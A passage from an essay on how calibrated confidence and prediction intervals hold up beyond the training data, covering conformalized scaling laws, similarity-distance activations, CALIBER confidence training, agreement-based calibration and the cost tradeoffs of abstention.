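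*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys later variants, including some that localise the intervals, fix the weights in advance or allow for shifts up to a stated size. These variants relax the assumption in different ways, but all still build their intervals from the errors found in the calibration cases.

### The loss of larger language models

The scaling laws that AI developers extrapolate to larger computing budgets typically predict a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

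$$\text{loss} = \text{floor} + A \times \text{compute}^{-\alpha}$$

and developers fit the three constants to smaller pilot runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with synthetic runs that the uncertainty band around such a forecast widens with distance from the pilot runs. The band assumes that the floor is known and that the formula continues to hold.

In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) tested how well intervals cover results beyond the fitted range, using data simulated to resemble Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. Nominal 95% intervals from ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, covered only 61.3% of held-out results at larger budgets. Conformal intervals with a 90% target, based on errors as a fraction of the loss, covered 89.7%.

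Part of that gap may come from the researchers' use of "joint" coverage. If this means that the results at all the larger budgets must fall inside their intervals, even well-calibrated intervals would score low. For example, ten independent 95% intervals all contain their outcomes only about 60% of the time.

The simulated data are a bigger limitation, because a simulated curve continues however the simulation makes it continue. Real pilot runs leave that open. Here are two curves with different floors, one 1.7 + 2C^−0.15 and the other 1.2 + 2.5C^−0.111, where C is the computing budget relative to the smallest pilot run:

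| Budget | Loss with floor 1.7 | Loss with floor 1.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.12 | 3.14 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 4.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1.74 | 10.9% |

If the pilot runs cover budgets from 1 to 100, a developer who fits the wrong curve will see errors below 1%. A conformal correction built from those errors would add about 1% to each side of the forecast, which is much too little at a budget of 10,000.

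Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say that their method has valid coverage for any fitted scaling law, without assumptions about the distribution of the errors. That can be true only if the errors at larger compute budgets are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and in this example they are not. *Practical Scaling Laws* more cautiously recommends taking the calibration runs from along the axis being extrapolated. To predict runs that use more compute, a developer would fit the curve to small runs and measure its errors on larger ones. This is an improvement, but the final forecast usually extrapolates further than the calibration runs did.

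Errors in one project are also a poor guide to errors in another. *Practical Scaling Laws* refitted the most widely cited formula to five published sets of real language model runs. On the tenth of runs that used the most compute, the formula's typical error was about 2% of the loss in two sets and nearly 10% in two others.

Real data on benchmark scores provide some encouraging evidence. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from two public leaderboards and found that nearly all of its 95% intervals contained the observed score. Most of the intervals' width came from scatter in the scores, not uncertainty about the fitted model. Such intervals would probably widen little with distance from the data, like the prediction intervals for skin cancer deaths at different latitudes.

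### Outputs that depend on distance from the training data

Instead of correcting a model's intervals afterwards, developers can make its confidence depend directly on how close an input is to the training data. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, does this for language models that classify text. The method replaces the softmax formula for class probabilities with one that has two extra ingredients:

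$$\text{probability of a class} \propto (2 + q)^{\,d \times \text{score}}$$

The method finds q by going through the training examples from nearest to furthest from the new input and counting how many in a row the model classified correctly and put in the same class as that input. The value d is roughly the share of held-out examples that were further from their nearest training example than the new input is from its own. It runs from 1 for very close inputs to 0 for inputs further away than any held-out example.

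Suppose there are two classes and the leading one is ahead by 3 points. Softmax always gives it 95%. With the new formula, its probability depends on where the input is:

| Input | q | d | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 0.8 | 99.99% |
| Distant, but its neighbours agree | 50 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Distant, and its nearest neighbour disagrees | 0 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Further than any labelled example | any | 0 | 50% |

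The formula therefore makes uncertainty rise with distance and reach its maximum at the edge of the labelled data, whereas the extra "none of these" class described earlier can become dominant much further out. But like the extrapolation grade for materials, the formula measures distance in the model's internal features, so an unfamiliar text that produces familiar features would still count as close.

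Schmaltz trained small classifiers on the internal features of two language models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The classifiers then had to judge short social media posts, which differ in topic, style and length. In a second task, they learned to check true-or-false statements written from templates and were tested on 245 statements that a language model had written. Each method accepted only predictions that met its 95% confidence threshold. For the new formula, Schmaltz added a rule that accepts a prediction only if similar held-out examples were reliable. These are the results for Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

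| Method | Reviews: accepted | Accuracy | Posts: accepted | Accuracy | Statements: accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's own softmax | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% | 97% | 84% |
| Small classifier with softmax | 84% | 99% | 9% | 85% | 41% | 87% |
| Small classifier with a Bayesian last layer | 82% | 99% | 7% | 94% | 38% | 88% |
| Small classifier with the new formula | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 12% | 100% |

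The new formula was the only method that kept its accuracy above 95% on both shifted tests. However, its perfect scores are based on only about 50 accepted posts and 29 accepted statements. A method with a true accuracy of 90% would still get 29 out of 29 right about one time in 20.

The small classifier accepted only 9% of the posts even with ordinary softmax, so much of the caution on them didn't come from the new formula. But 15% of its acceptances with ordinary softmax were wrong.

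With Mixtral, a larger model, no setting reached 95% reliability on held-out template statements, so the method refused all 245 new statements. At a target of 94%, it accepted 19% of them and was right on 96% of those. Refusing everything is a useful warning, but a user who depends on the system might be surprised that a one-point change in the target affects the results so much.

These tests compare familiar texts with shifted ones, and an appendix adds texts with their words shuffled. None of them increases the distance from the familiar texts in steps, so they don't show how closely the formula's probabilities would follow a gradual fall in accuracy. Schmaltz also notes that, without outside information, the formula can't detect a change in how texts relate to labels.

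### Training a model to state better confidence

*CALIBER* trains language models to report how likely they are to be right, both before and after they reason. The model answers each training question several times. The reward for the estimate before reasoning depends on how close it is to the share of answers that were right, and the reward for the estimate after reasoning depends on whether that particular answer was right. A separate reward for correct answers stops the model from scoring well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

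All the training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers then tested the model on three other kinds of question: general knowledge (TriviaQA), difficult multiple-choice science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table shows results for the model with 7 billion parameters. The gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, and the ranking score is how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one:

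| Questions | Accuracy | Gap before training | Gap after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 21 | 3 | 64.4% | 80.6% |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 28 | 8 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| GPQA | 38% | 42 | 9 | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 72 | 30 | 59.2% | 66.9% |

Training on mathematics clearly helped on the other questions too. On GPQA, it improved the average level of confidence but not the ranking, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The biology forecaster in the previous section showed a similar pattern on untrained topics, where its calibration improved but its ranking hardly did. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, did improve its ranking on GPQA, from 63% to 73%.

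The trained model was less confident on SimpleQA than on mathematics, but not by enough. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 5%, so nearly all of its calibration error must be overconfidence, which puts its average confidence at about 35%. That is a little over 40 points lower than on mathematics, while accuracy was 73 points lower. Before training, confidence fell by only about 20 points, so training roughly doubled the drop. A forecaster that gave 5% to every answer would have a better Brier score on SimpleQA than the trained model, 0.05 against 0.16.

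*CALIBER* calls SimpleQA a more extreme shift, but its evidence for this is the model's low accuracy on those questions. The three question sets differ from the training problems in subject, format and difficulty at the same time. They are also new only to the confidence training, since the underlying model had already learned from a lot of general text. The results show that calibration gets worse on harder question sets, but not how it changes with distance from the training data, which was not measured separately.

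Good results on familiar questions did not predict which corrections would work on unfamiliar ones. Swapping the two training targets barely changed the gap on mathematics (2.4 points against 2.8) but widened it on SimpleQA from 30 points to 53. In the larger model, a rival method had a gap of only 2.3 points on mathematics, but its ranking score was 51%, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It had roughly learned the average accuracy on mathematics, and on SimpleQA its gap was 76 points.

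A correction can even make calibration worse. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) have a model answer each calibration question twice, then adjust its token probabilities to match how often the two answers agree, which requires no answer key. On mathematics questions like those used for tuning, this cut the average gap from 10 points to 4.5. When they tuned the correction on one set of mathematics questions and tested it on another, the gap rose from 10 points to 14.

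The correction did help when the language changed (from 13.5 points to 8) or when the model moved between sets of factual questions (from 29 to 18). A version that also learned from the model's internal state did better than the uncorrected probabilities in all three comparisons, though only slightly in mathematics. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee no longer applies once the questions change.

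### What abstention costs

A model that can't give a reliable answer can abstain, for example whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Zollo and colleagues tried refusing between 5% and 90% of questions and found that the remaining answers were more accurate when they used their method to choose which questions to refuse than when they used token probabilities or stated confidence. The test questions resembled those used for tuning. On unfamiliar questions, a threshold can let through too many wrong answers if the model's confidence stays high, or make the model refuse nearly everything if its confidence falls.

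In Schmaltz's tests, Phi-3.5's own softmax accepted 96% of the social media posts, although more than a fifth of its answers were wrong. The new formula rejected about 99% of the posts, even though the language model on its own had classified about 3,500 of the 4,750 correctly. The formula also accepted fewer of the familiar texts, the film reviews. At the same 99% accuracy, it accepted about 250 fewer reviews (16 percentage points) than the small classifier with softmax.

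Which is better depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point and a refusal 0. The accuracy and acceptance figures for the posts then give these totals per 100 posts:

| Method | A mistake costs 1 | A mistake costs 4 | A mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's own softmax | 54 | −10 | −348 |
| Small classifier with a Bayesian last layer | 6 | 5 | −2 |
| Small classifier with the new formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |

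Someone measuring public opinion about a film would do best with the overconfident model, because individual mistakes hardly matter. The most cautious method does best only when mistakes are very serious, and even then it provides almost no benefit.

Most of this loss is avoidable if people can label some cases from the new setting. With 99 such cases chosen at random, split conformal prediction can give 90% intervals whose actual coverage is typically within about 3 points of the target. The intervals are valid for further cases from that setting because the calibration cases come from it. They may still be very wide, and the method can't be used where no labels exist yet, as with a record flood or a computing budget that nobody has used.
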